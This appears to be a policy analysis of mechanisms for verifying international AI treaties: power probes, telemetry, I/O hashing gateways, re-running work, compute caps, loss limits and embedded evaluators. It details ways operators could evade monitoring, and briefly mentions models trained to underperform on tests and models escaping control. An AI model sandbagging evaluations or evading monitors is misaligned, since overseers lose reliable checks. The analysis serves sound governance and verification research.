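Choussat and Khoja propose placing inspectors inside AI companies. The inspectors could start checking the logs of which jobs used which chips, and for how long, right away. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that such access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. But this access exposes trade secrets, and a dishonest operator could alter the logs.

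Chips also report their own power use, temperature and memory activity. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used such readings from nine types of chip to distinguish training from other work. Their classifier was correct about 98 percent of the time, but it caught only 43 percent of the best-disguised training. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) point out that the operator's software collects the readings, so it could replay old ones from a permitted job while the chips did something else.

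### Power measurements

An inspector's own sensor avoids that weakness. Each training step ends by updating the model's parameters. The update mostly moves data in and out of memory, so the chip briefly draws less power.

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models it was not trained on.

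They then disguised training as inference in four ways and tested the classifier on each disguise after showing it only the other three. It caught at least 99 percent of the training under three of the disguises. Under the fourth, which mixed small updates with a lot of inference, it caught 48 to 88 percent, depending on the model. An extra rule that looked for the dip in power raised this to at least 98 percent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

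A cheater might invent a disguise that no classifier has seen. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, therefore trained a detector only on declared work, so that it would raise an alarm at anything else. It was also tested on a single H200, where it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within inference, typically after three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would have about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for many chips raising them at once, as would happen in a large training run.

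The detector's accuracy depends on its recordings of permitted work. When Kimpson left out recordings of the idle chip, the detector raised the alarm almost constantly whenever the chip was idle, so inspectors would have noticed the mistake. Contaminated recordings were more dangerous. Once training made up about 5 percent of the recordings used to set the alarm level, the detector missed all of the training that was hardest to detect, and there were no extra false alarms to alert inspectors to the problem. Kimpson recommends that inspectors watch the recordings being made and regularly test the detector with training that closely resembles permitted work.

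Fitting a probe to every chip would take a lot of work. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) studied whether one meter for a whole facility would be enough. The chips in an ordinary training run alternate between computing and exchanging results, so the site's power rises and falls about once a second. In simulations, a meter that took two readings a second detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a 1 percent false-alarm rate. The best disguise escaped detection in up to 73 percent of five-minute periods, but over a full day the meter detected at least 87 percent of the runs that used it. In small training experiments, this disguise required 93 to 267 percent more compute to get equally good results.

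These results come entirely from simulated power data, and the simulated cheater devoted nine-tenths of the AI workload's power to the hidden run. In the example above, the run would take only 8 percent of the site's capacity, so its power rhythm would be much harder to detect unless inspectors metered smaller groups of servers.

Power readings are much worse at showing how much computing took place. The energy an operation takes depends on the number format and even on the numbers themselves. On Nvidia's A100, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured anything from 0.8 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule. The most hidden work a meter could miss is roughly:

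hidden operations = (uncertainty about the energy of declared work + uncertainty about overhead) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

Suppose inspectors know that the declared work used a 16-bit format. Each operation could still have taken between 1.10 and 2.19 trillionths of a joule. A hidden 8-bit operation can take as little as 0.51, so the uncertainty about one declared operation is enough to conceal two hidden ones, as long as the chip has time for them. Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much hidden work a meter might miss, as a share of the chip's capacity for declared work:

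| What inspectors know or assume | Largest hidden share |
|---|---|
| Power use and the number format of declared work | 116% |
| Also the energy the declared work takes when they re-run it | 34% |
| Also that hidden work resembles two AI workloads the team measured | 7.1% |
| Also that the chip is never cold and idle | 5.9% |

The first figure exceeds 100 percent because 8-bit operations run faster than 16-bit ones. It is a theoretical maximum, but in a test the team hid work equal to 41 percent of capacity. The lower figures hold only if inspectors also know the chip's clock speed, and there is not yet a usable method of checking it. Even 5.9 percent would be too much for the example site. If the A100 result applied there, which nobody has tested, the operator could use the hidden share to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about six and a half months.

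A very sensitive probe could also be used for spying. Gargiulo and Kulp note that researchers have recovered the structure and parameters of AI models from physical signals. An agreement could reduce this risk by limiting how often the probe takes readings. Their classifier worked almost as well on data with 256 times fewer readings.

### Devices that record network traffic

A training run is of little use to a cheater who can't get the finished model or its answers out of the building. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a gateway on every connection between a data center and the outside world. It would work as follows:

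1. The gateway computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of all the data that enters or leaves.
2. Only the hashes go to the inspectors. The operator stores the data.
3. Inspectors later pick some hashes and ask for the data behind them.
4. The operator sends that data to a secure facility, which checks that it matches the hashes and that the declared work really produced it.

The gateway would also rewrite the addressing information and timing of messages, which a cheater could otherwise use to send hidden data. A cheater might instead hide data in the wording of a chatbot's answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to detect this by re-running the model, and tests it on models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters.

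The gateway exposes few secrets, but so far it is only a design. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The gateway would show what data left through it, but not directly what the chips did inside the building. Inspectors would also have to watch the doors, since someone could carry a finished model out on a few drives.

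Taps on the connections between chips would reveal more about the work itself. Baker and colleagues list two unsolved problems: building suitable taps and proving from the recorded traffic that a cluster ran only the declared job.

### Re-running samples of declared work

The most direct way to test a declaration is to repeat some of the work. The operator divides its records into segments, such as the stretch of training between two saved copies of a model, and gives inspectors a hash of each. Inspectors then choose segments at random, and the operator takes the saved model, data and code for those segments to a neutral data center like the one Harack's team proposed. Computers there repeat the work and compare the results.

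If a fraction f of the segments is false and inspectors check n of them, the chance of catching at least one is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

Suppose the operator of the example site recorded the hidden run as ordinary customer service. Over a year, inspectors would need this many checks:

| Hidden run | False share of records | Checks for a 95% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 8% | 36 | 56 |
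| 10^25 FLOP | 0.8% | 373 | 574 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 0.08% | about 3,700 | about 5,800 |

The number of checks needed depends on the false share, not on the size of the data center. The compute needed for each check depends on the size of the segment. If each check takes 1,000 chip-days, 36 checks would occupy about 100 H100s for a year, and 3,700 would occupy about 10,000. Shorter segments would take less compute to repeat, but the operator would have to save the model more often.

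The formula assumes that the records are complete. If the operator leaves out the hidden run, every recorded segment is true, so f is zero and no number of checks will find it. Inspectors therefore have to compare the total chip time in the records with the number of chips in the building. They must also choose which segments to check only after the operator has handed over the hashes, or the operator could prepare honest records for just those segments.

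It also assumes that repeating a false segment reveals the lie. An operator might instead exaggerate how long each genuine job took. Every result would match, yet the operator would have gained 8 percent of the chip time. To catch this, inspectors need to know how fast a job should have run, which Baker and colleagues consider another open research problem. DeepSeek's figures for V3 show why, because they left room for a good deal of unreported work.

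An honestly reported computation doesn't always give the same result when it is repeated. Computers round numbers at each step, so adding them in a different order can change the last digits, and these small differences build up during training. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters using software that fixes the order of every calculation, so anyone can repeat a step on a different kind of chip and get exactly the same result. Training cost about five times as much as with ordinary optimized software. The run was also small, at about 4 × 10^21 FLOP by the usual rule of thumb.

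Other tests slowed training much less. *ReplayAudit* (2026) exactly reproduced 2,100 steps of fine-tuning on models with 7 billion to 14 billion parameters, and each step took about 9 to 13 percent longer than usual. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) combined quick fingerprints of each training step with occasional re-runs. This made training a 2-billion-parameter model at most 19 percent slower, but the fast version assumes that the operator can't break into the program that signs the records. That assumption may be reasonable for scientists checking each other's papers, which is what the system was designed for, but not for a treaty. *OVIG* (2026) tolerates small numerical differences, because exact repetition is hard to combine with the optimizations that make training fast.

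Inference is easier to check. A language model chooses each token partly at random, so *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) had the operator and the inspector use the same random numbers, and more than 98 percent of their tokens matched. Within 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly detect whether the operator had substituted a compressed version of the model. An operator could otherwise serve customers with a model that needs less computing power than the one it declared, and use the chips it saved for training.

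Zero-knowledge proofs show mathematically that a calculation was correct without revealing its contents. In principle, they could replace both the re-runs and the neutral data center, but they are still far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes about 44 minutes to produce a proof for one token from a model with 7 billion parameters.

Re-runs therefore still depend on the neutral data center. Harack's team weren't sure anyone could build one, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls such shared infrastructure "a tall order".

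### Limits on connections between chips

An agreement could make training impractical at sites that claim to do only inference, instead of monitoring it. The same report suggests putting chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything else.

This could work because inference sends out much less data than training. At 40 percent of their rated speed, 128 H100s running the hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters would produce at most about 256,000 tokens a second, or about 1 megabyte a second at 4 bytes per token. If the groups trained the model together, each group would have to share 200 gigabytes of changes every time they combined their work. At 1 megabyte a second, each exchange would take more than two days.

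A single group would need 62 years for a training run of 10^26 FLOP and six years for 10^25, but less than eight months for 10^24. MIRI's limit would therefore require smaller groups. Distributed training could partly get around the restriction, but in Rahman's simulations it became far more expensive at 10 megabits per second, roughly the speed in this example. Governments could hardly impose that speed on everyone, but inspectors could enforce it inside a declared data center.

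This method reveals almost nothing about the operator's code and, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would need only minor changes to existing technology. Inspectors would have to check the cables and keep watching them. Under the limit, an operator could still use these chips for part of reinforcement learning, because generating a model's practice attempts is inference. The chips could then send the text of the attempts to another site for training.

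### Security features on the chips

A chip can provide the most detailed evidence because it handles the code and data directly. Some AI chips already check that they start up with approved software and can run a job in a protected area that even the computer's owner can't read. With further work, these features could produce signed records of which program and model a chip ran.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes putting a secure processor beside each AI chip. The processor would issue receipts for individual pieces of work and combine them into a general statement, for example that a job complied with the rules, without revealing the model or data. One unsolved problem is that an operator could compute some results elsewhere and bring them in disguised as training data. In 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that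 engineers could design and test one version of the processor in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

The main weakness of chip-based checks is security. *OVIG* calls them an "important but incomplete trust boundary" because researchers keep finding ways around the protection. The manufacturer could also build a secret flaw into the chip. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey that found no single inspection technique could reliably rule out flaws planted by a highly capable opponent, and a software update cannot repair them.

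### When the host government tampers with the equipment

A hawk can reply that the Chinese government would control the building, the guards and the electricity supply, and could tamper with any device inside. Verification researchers concede that cheaters could probably get around the current technical methods. The recent tests give little reason to think otherwise, because most used one chip or a small model, and none pitted the methods against a government's intelligence service.

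One response is to keep the inspectors' equipment separate from the operator's. A current probe doesn't depend on the chip's software, and inspectors can seal it in a case that shows whether anyone has tampered with it. But it measures current only in the cables it is attached to. Kimpson's probe missed the current that the H200 drew through its slot in the computer, so inspectors would have to check the wiring as well.

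Cankaya and colleagues go further and avoid any processor that both sides must trust. In their gateway, a piece of glass splits the light in an optical cable so that each side receives its own copy. The inspectors' computer calculates the hashes, and the operator sees each one as it leaves and can confirm that it contains no other information. When the gateway needs random numbers, both sides contribute, so neither can control the result. This addresses Feith's fear of foreign components, because each government can rely on computers it chose itself.

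The design still depends on someone guarding the building against hidden cables and transmitters. It replaces the very difficult problem of proving that a chip has no secret flaw with the more familiar one of watching doors, walls and wires. Inspectors would have to live near the site and have access at any hour.

A government could also cut off the monitoring and blame a fault. At the example site, all 100,000 chips together could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days, so an agreement could not allow weeks for repairs. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest switching off any chips that inspectors can't check and verifying that they stay off. This needs no advanced technology, but the operator would lose the use of the chips whenever the monitoring equipment failed, even if the fault was genuine.

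## Limits that would keep up with better algorithms

Even with perfect inspection, a developer could use better algorithms to stay under the compute limit and still build the kind of model it was meant to prevent. To stop this, an agreement would have to lower the limit as algorithms improve, slow that improvement, or restrict something other than the compute used in one training run.

Most of the detailed proposals date from the second half of 2026 and were written for American companies. In late July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for "pacing the frontier". *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses "pacing" to mean controlling when AI systems above a given level of capability appear. It recommends much the same measures for domestic and international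 use.

### Thresholds that fall over time

An agreement could set a schedule in advance, for instance by cutting a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to a sixth of its value every year. Inspectors would go on checking compute as before. The difficulty is that negotiators would have to guess how fast methods will improve, and any error grows:

compute allowed ÷ compute intended = (actual annual gain ÷ assumed annual gain)^years

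If negotiators assumed a sixfold annual gain in algorithmic efficiency and the real gain was ninefold, the threshold would allow 2.25 times too much compute after two years. If the real gain was threefold, it would allow only a quarter of the compute they intended and ban models they had meant to permit.

Regular reviews would avoid the guess. Under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, an executive council could change the thresholds after the treaty took effect. They would start the council with only two members, the United States and China, because a small group can act faster. But either member could block a cut. A government whose developers had secretly found better methods would benefit most from an outdated limit, so it would have a reason to insist that no cut was necessary.

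The treaty could instead make the scheduled cut automatic unless both governments voted to stop it, so neither could block it alone. Both would still have to approve a faster cut if algorithms improved more quickly than the schedule assumed, and they would need evidence of that improvement. Evidence from published models would not cover methods that developers kept secret.

Lower thresholds also make hidden sites harder to find. If the threshold fell sixfold a year, a 100-day run that just exceeded it would need 29,000 H100s at the start, 10,000 after seven months, and about 130 after three years. Ten thousand is about the fewest that outsiders can reliably spot. Keeping the threshold at 10^26 FLOP would not avoid this problem, because better algorithms would still let developers train a model with the feared capabilities on just as few chips, and doing so would be legal.

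A falling threshold would also affect many more people. After three years it would be 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, slightly less than the compute used to train Covenant-72B over the internet. Inspectors who began with a few giant companies would by then be dealing with universities and start-ups.

### Restrictions on research

If researchers stopped finding better methods, a fixed threshold would stay meaningful. Another reason to restrict research is that when a limit applies only to training, developers can keep discovering improvements they aren't allowed to use at full scale. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, call this stock of unused progress an overhang. Thieves could steal it, and a company or country that broke the limit could use it to catch up very quickly. They think nearly every proposal for slowing AI creates some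 type of overhang, but they would favor a limit much more if it also restricted this one.

Scher and colleagues would ban research that advances toward superhuman AI and research that would make the agreement harder to verify. The second kind would presumably include better ways to train a model across many small sites. Governments would enforce the ban through their own laws, and verifiers would rely on methods such as interviews and whistleblowers.

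Limits would have to keep up with better algorithms because research on algorithms can leave very few physical traces. The largest models in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments had 29 million parameters. Training one on 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio, would take about 10^17 FLOP, which one H100 can perform in about four minutes. The draft treaty requires no approval for runs below 10^22 FLOP, a hundred thousand times as many.

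Small experiments can mislead, however. Gundlach and colleagues found that the most valuable improvements helped more as training runs grew, so a secret researcher with a few chips might not be able to tell which ideas were worth using. The limit on training and the ban on research would therefore support each other. The ban would also be easier to enforce against large groups than against individuals, because a company with hundreds of people working on better training methods would have trouble keeping them all quiet.

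A determined developer would more likely disguise the research than hide it. If a ban covered techniques for training models more efficiently but allowed techniques for running finished models more efficiently, officials would have to tell the two apart, which would be difficult because many techniques do both. Researchers could also call a project safety work, since studying how models learn can help people both control them and train them more efficiently.

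A ban on research would be the hardest of these limits to verify between rival states. A government that wanted the research done could move it to a military laboratory and decide whom the inspectors met. Its scientists might fear prison more than they trusted promises of protection. The ban would also constrain rivals unequally, because an American researcher who saw a violation could call a journalist. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up the American lead, risk leaking sensitive information and create some openings for authoritarian abuse, though they think the present course is more dangerous.

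### Caps on research computing

Larsen and Dean would cap the share of a company's computing that goes to making AI more capable. Their estimate of a one-year delay assumed a cap of 15 percent. Such a cap would slow the search for better algorithms by leaving less computing for experiments and for the AI systems that help with them.

To check the cap, companies would make what Larsen and Dean call verified compute allocation disclosures, in four steps:

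1. The company logs every computing job, with the type of chip, the chip-hours and the person or account responsible. For research jobs it also records the code and data, and links each job to any AI agents that started it or that it started. For work done for customers, it records whether the results will later feed into training.
2. The company converts the chip-hours into a common unit such as H100-equivalents. AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else, and the company estimates how much of its computing stood idle.
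3. The company publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, together with its methods and an estimate of the error. It also describes about 30 randomly chosen projects that it did not count as capabilities research. Projects that used more computing are more likely to be chosen.
4. An independent auditor verifies the disclosure.

In a hypothetical example, a company uses 64 percent of its computing power for capabilities research and another 2 percent for customer work that later feeds into training. Pacing reduces this combined share from 66 to 20 percent, while other work for customers rises from 19 to 51 percent. The company could therefore keep earning money from its chips, which may make a cap easier to accept than an order to switch them off.

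The obvious way to cheat on a limit on capabilities research is to call the research something else. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, looked for a definition that would still work if companies relabeled their projects. The safest definition would count everything an AI company does, but they would exempt some work so that companies could spend the rest of their computing on safety and on serving the public. They would count doubtful cases as capabilities research. They treat activities that use very little computing as negligible, which is sensible for a limit on computing but would still let someone test a clever idea in four minutes on one chip.

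A company could also move research to computers outside the audit. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that this threatens almost any limit on what goes into AI research, even one not defined in terms of computing, because people can do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. Lifland therefore wants verified disclosures of compute allocation in place before any such limit.

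Larsen and Dean concede that their basic method is too weak to verify a slowdown, since a cap would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They argue that extra measures could keep the error to about 6 percent even then. If this means 6 percent of a company's total computing, a company with a 15 percent cap could secretly use 21 percent. It would then make progress about 16 percent faster than if it obeyed the cap, by the formula Tadepalli applied to Anthropic. The figure would be 40 percent if AI systems running on the same chips did all the research, but a slowdown could still work in either case.

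An error of that size would defeat a ban on individual training runs, because six percent of China's estimated stock of chips could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 24 days. A cap on research computing would work with looser inspection because it aims to reduce a company's average speed rather than prevent a single event.

Some researchers would instead restrict the AI systems that help with research. Under a "deployment lag" of six months, for example, a company could use only models at least six months old for its own AI research. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) rates computing caps as similar to or slightly better than lags. It rates combining the two as best, if politics allowed, because caps slow research at once while lags have longer-term benefits. Inspectors would still need the logs to see which models were doing the research.

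### Limits on pretraining loss

The most direct answer to the algorithmic objection would be to limit a model's capability, however little computing went into it. That requires a measure of capability that both sides accept. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using pretraining loss.

During pretraining, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss depends on the probability it gave to the one that really came next:

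loss = −(sum of ln(probability of the correct token)) ÷ number of tokens

A better predictor has a lower loss, also called log-perplexity. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 0.69 means that the model gives the correct token an average probability (geometric mean) of one half.

GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, and to cross each one only after reaching a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One such milestone is a successor to reading a model's written reasoning for signs of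 trouble.

A limit on how low a model's loss may go would cover improvements in pretraining that a compute threshold misses. If a secret algorithm let a developer reach a loss of 0.70 with a tenth of the compute, the model would still violate a minimum loss of 0.75.

Comparing losses across companies is harder, because they divide text into tokens differently. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 100. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.77. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this distortion. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared set of test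 texts.

Kaplan replied by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve, along with the objection that loss misses reinforcement learning. OpenAI's models show how much it can miss. The scores below are on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists them:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
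| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the most capable of the four. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A limit set just below GPT-4's level would have permitted nearly everything OpenAI released in that time.

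How much a limit on loss would slow progress depends on how far developers can get without better pretraining. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared reasoning models whose parameters are public. Among models with the same loss, capability rose about half as fast as at the frontier of public models, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. If closed models behave the same way, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure they do, especially if a limit left developers with no other way to improve. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that existing pretrained models are good enough for reinforcement learning to turn them into superhuman AI researchers.

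According to oaoage, Kaplan warns that a limit would push companies toward reinforcement learning, which could be the more dangerous way to gain capability.

Developers could also manipulate the number. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model trained never to write the letter Z. It would give zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its measured loss would be infinite, yet it could be highly capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but subtler ones are harder to spot, so auditors would need to read the training code and data. They might also briefly train the model themselves to bring out abilities the developer had hidden.

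Sometimes it would be unclear whether a developer was cheating. A test of next-token prediction might understate the abilities of models trained to predict several tokens at once, but a company might train its models that way for ordinary technical reasons, as DeepSeek did with V3.

Kaplan would combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Together, these would close the gap left by reinforcement learning. But a developer could train a model to do badly on tests of skill and reverse the training later.

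### Evaluators inside companies

All these measures work better if someone can see how a company develops its models. Amodei (2026) made this the first of three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators continuous access like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. His second step is coordination among companies in democratic countries, and his third is coordination with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible".

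Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and by November it had begun working with embedded evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed that legislation require such evaluators, along with audits and speed limits to prevent fully automated self-improvement. He noted that Trump's voluntary accord with the AI companies recommended similar steps.

The best test of the idea so far is METR's assessment of Anthropic, which began in August, before Amodei published his plan. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time evaluators inside the company for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR, but gave it free use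 of its models.

This team was small, but it detected a doubling in the pace of improvement that growth in training compute did not explain and that inspectors of compute would miss. It also publicly disagreed with its host, Anthropic. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but unlike the company, they thought it plausible that these models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

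The estimate was imprecise even with this access. According to Bot Mutiny, METR would not have been surprised if the true pace were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the old pace. If algorithmic efficiency had been growing sixfold a year and sped up in the same proportion, the annual gain would now be between 10-fold and 200-fold. A council reviewing a compute threshold would struggle to choose next year's figure from a range that wide.

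The larger difficulty is secrecy. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public, and it redacted most of the key evidence. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether the findings depended on the missing material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid. Much of the hidden evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so even readers who trust METR's honesty can't check its judgment.

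### When the other party is a rival state

The proposals for research caps, loss limits and embedded evaluators were all developed as rules for companies under one government, which can punish companies that lie. Larsen and Dean would like companies to put their computing figures in a document that carries real liability, such as a financial report, and expect chief executives and boards would then check the figures carefully. But a Chinese company that misreported its research on Beijing's orders would face no penalty in a Chinese court. American and Chinese officials would each have the same problem with an auditor from the other country.

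A domestic regulator also knows most of the companies it has to watch, but a rival government could let evaluators into its well-known AI companies and do the forbidden work in a ministry the evaluators had never heard of. Research caps, loss limits and embedded evaluators apply only to declared computing and models, so all three still depend on counting chips and searching for hidden sites.

Redaction would also become a matter between governments. METR doesn't build frontier models, so Anthropic could show it the evidence and worry only about what METR published. A Chinese evaluator would report to a government whose companies compete with Anthropic. A full report would reveal Anthropic's best methods to Beijing. If the evaluator could send only its conclusion, Beijing would have to accept a judgment about its rival without seeing the evidence, as METR's readers do now.

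The measures that would best detect a secret algorithm are also the most likely to give it away. A falling compute threshold reveals nothing about methods. A neutral data center of the kind Harack's team proposed could measure a model's loss and release only that number. Even the number is sensitive, since Pachocki hesitated to publish OpenAI's figures because they show competitors where the company stands. The logs for a research cap contain code and datasets, and an embedded evaluator might see nearly everything.

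Two rivals might still accept a narrow version. Evaluators from both countries could work together at a neutral site, test declared models on an agreed set of tasks, and report only whether each model was above or below the limit. This would catch a surprisingly capable model trained with little compute, provided its developer submitted the real model. Inspectors could check that by matching the submitted model to its training records.

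Some advocates would start by limiting American companies. Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing these companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to distill and worse algorithms to steal. A hawk would reply that China can also make progress by itself. Scher and colleagues, who want a global halt, think the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone.

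## How much undetected cheating an agreement could tolerate

Verification researchers concede that inspectors would miss some cheating, and many hawks think even a little could be disastrous. Whether the hawks are right depends on how much a cheater could gain before anyone noticed, and on whether the other country would still have time to respond.

### The standard for the INF Treaty

The US Senate debated a similar question in 1988, when it considered the INF Treaty, which would require the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their land-based intermediate-range missiles. Paul Nitze, who advised President Reagan on arms control, told senators that no inspections could rule out a few hidden Soviet missiles. But he thought the Soviets could keep a militarily significant secret force "only at great cost and risk", according to a press report, *INF TREATY SAFEGUARDS UNPRECEDENTED*.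 They could not test-fire the hidden missiles, so they would gradually lose confidence that the missiles worked. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that William Colby, a former CIA director, agreed that the Soviets could hide several weapons but not "an effective military force".

Nitze's standard was that the United States should be able to detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond. The CIA's *DDCI STATEMENT BEFORE THE SENATE SELECT COMMITTEE ON INTELLIGENCE* gives the same test and adds that the ability to detect and respond deters cheating. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a LessWrong post, applies the idea to AI, arguing that inspectors should be very likely to catch any evasion that is not "too small to be consequential".

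Critics of the INF Treaty doubted both halves of the standard. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* argued that the Soviets had broken earlier treaties, often in militarily significant ways, and that the prospect of detection had not stopped them. The foundation's *A Positive Compliance Regime for the INF Treaty* said that American governments had failed to react effectively since 1961, so the Soviets had kept what they gained. Allan Krass took a middle position in *Verification: How Much Is Enough?*, a 1985 book for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. He concluded that verification deters large secret violations but does little to stop a country from stretching a limit slightly or exploiting vague wording.

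Nitze's reassurance about hidden missiles doesn't apply to AI, because developers can test a secret model inside the building where they trained it and so would grow more confident in it over time.

### When a violation would matter

A country that secretly trained one model above the limit would not necessarily gain much, because the model might be no better than those its rival already had. To win a decisive lead, the country would probably have to keep a large project going for years.

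The answer is different if the limit exists to prevent a model that could escape human control. One successful secret run might then be enough to cause the harm, and the other country could not undo it by resuming its own research. Inspectors would have to find the project before the model was finished, and the response, such as sanctions or a military strike, would have to stop it. Daley would not call it a warning if inspectors detected a forbidden run only after the developer had trained and copied the model.

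The same amount of cheating also matters more under a stricter agreement. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), Coe and Vaynman compare a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons with a complete ban. A few secret bombs change the balance much more when the other side has none. Similarly, a secret AI project could gain on the declared projects even by progressing slowly if they had all stopped, but it would have to progress faster than they did if the agreement let them continue.

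### A worked example

Suppose both countries halt frontier development and China cheats. The example makes these assumptions:

- American developers are eight months ahead at the start, as McGuire estimated.
- Chinese developers had been using 1 million H100-equivalents for research, half of China's estimated stock.
- The secret project has 100,000, a tenth as many.
- With a tenth of the computing power, research goes six times more slowly.
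- After the United States discovers the project, American developers need six months to return to full speed.

The secret project would have about 0.5 percent of the world's AI chips. A comment on the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* quotes the group's estimate that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power before a deal without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of the diversion. The sixfold slowdown also comes from the AI Futures Project, which gives an 80 percent range of 3.5 to 8. That estimate is for an intelligence explosion, and the example assumes it also holds for ordinary research. The six months for restarting is a guess.

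The United States can then tolerate a delay in detection of:

longest tolerable delay = (American lead + lead China needs) × slowdown − restart time

If China needed to be a year ahead to gain a decisive advantage, its secret project would have to make 20 months' worth of progress, 8 to catch up and 12 to pull ahead. At a sixth of the normal speed, this would take ten years. Subtracting six months for the American restart leaves nine and a half years to find the project.

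The result changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Starting position and speed of secret research | If a 12-month lead is decisive | If a 3-month lead is decisive |
|---|---|---|
| United States 8 months ahead | 9.5 years | 5 years |
| United States 8 months ahead, secret research twice as fast | 4.5 years | 2 years 3 months |
| Countries level | 5.5 years | 1 year |
| Countries level, secret research twice as fast | 2.5 years | 3 months |

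The countries could start with equally capable AI if, for instance, China stole the best American models just before the halt. Secret research could go twice as fast if AI did more of the work, since METR estimated that the speed of Anthropic's progress had already doubled. Better algorithms would also make the secret project smaller, so inspectors would probably take longer to find it.

If inspectors took 18 months to discover the project, the agreement would pass Nitze's test in six of the eight cases. It would fail in the two where the countries started level and a three-month lead was decisive. A hawk who finds those two cases realistic can therefore disagree about the treaty with a researcher who finds the first case realistic, even if they agree about what monitoring can detect.

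The slowdown is also uncertain. Across the AI Futures Project's range, the nine and a half years in the first case could be anywhere from about five to thirteen. But an agreement meant to last only a few years could still work if inspectors never found a hidden project, as long as the project needed longer than that to become decisive. Astral Codex Ten gives this as one reason to use the time well, and another is that arms control agreements often do not last. The United States withdrew from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran after less than three years.

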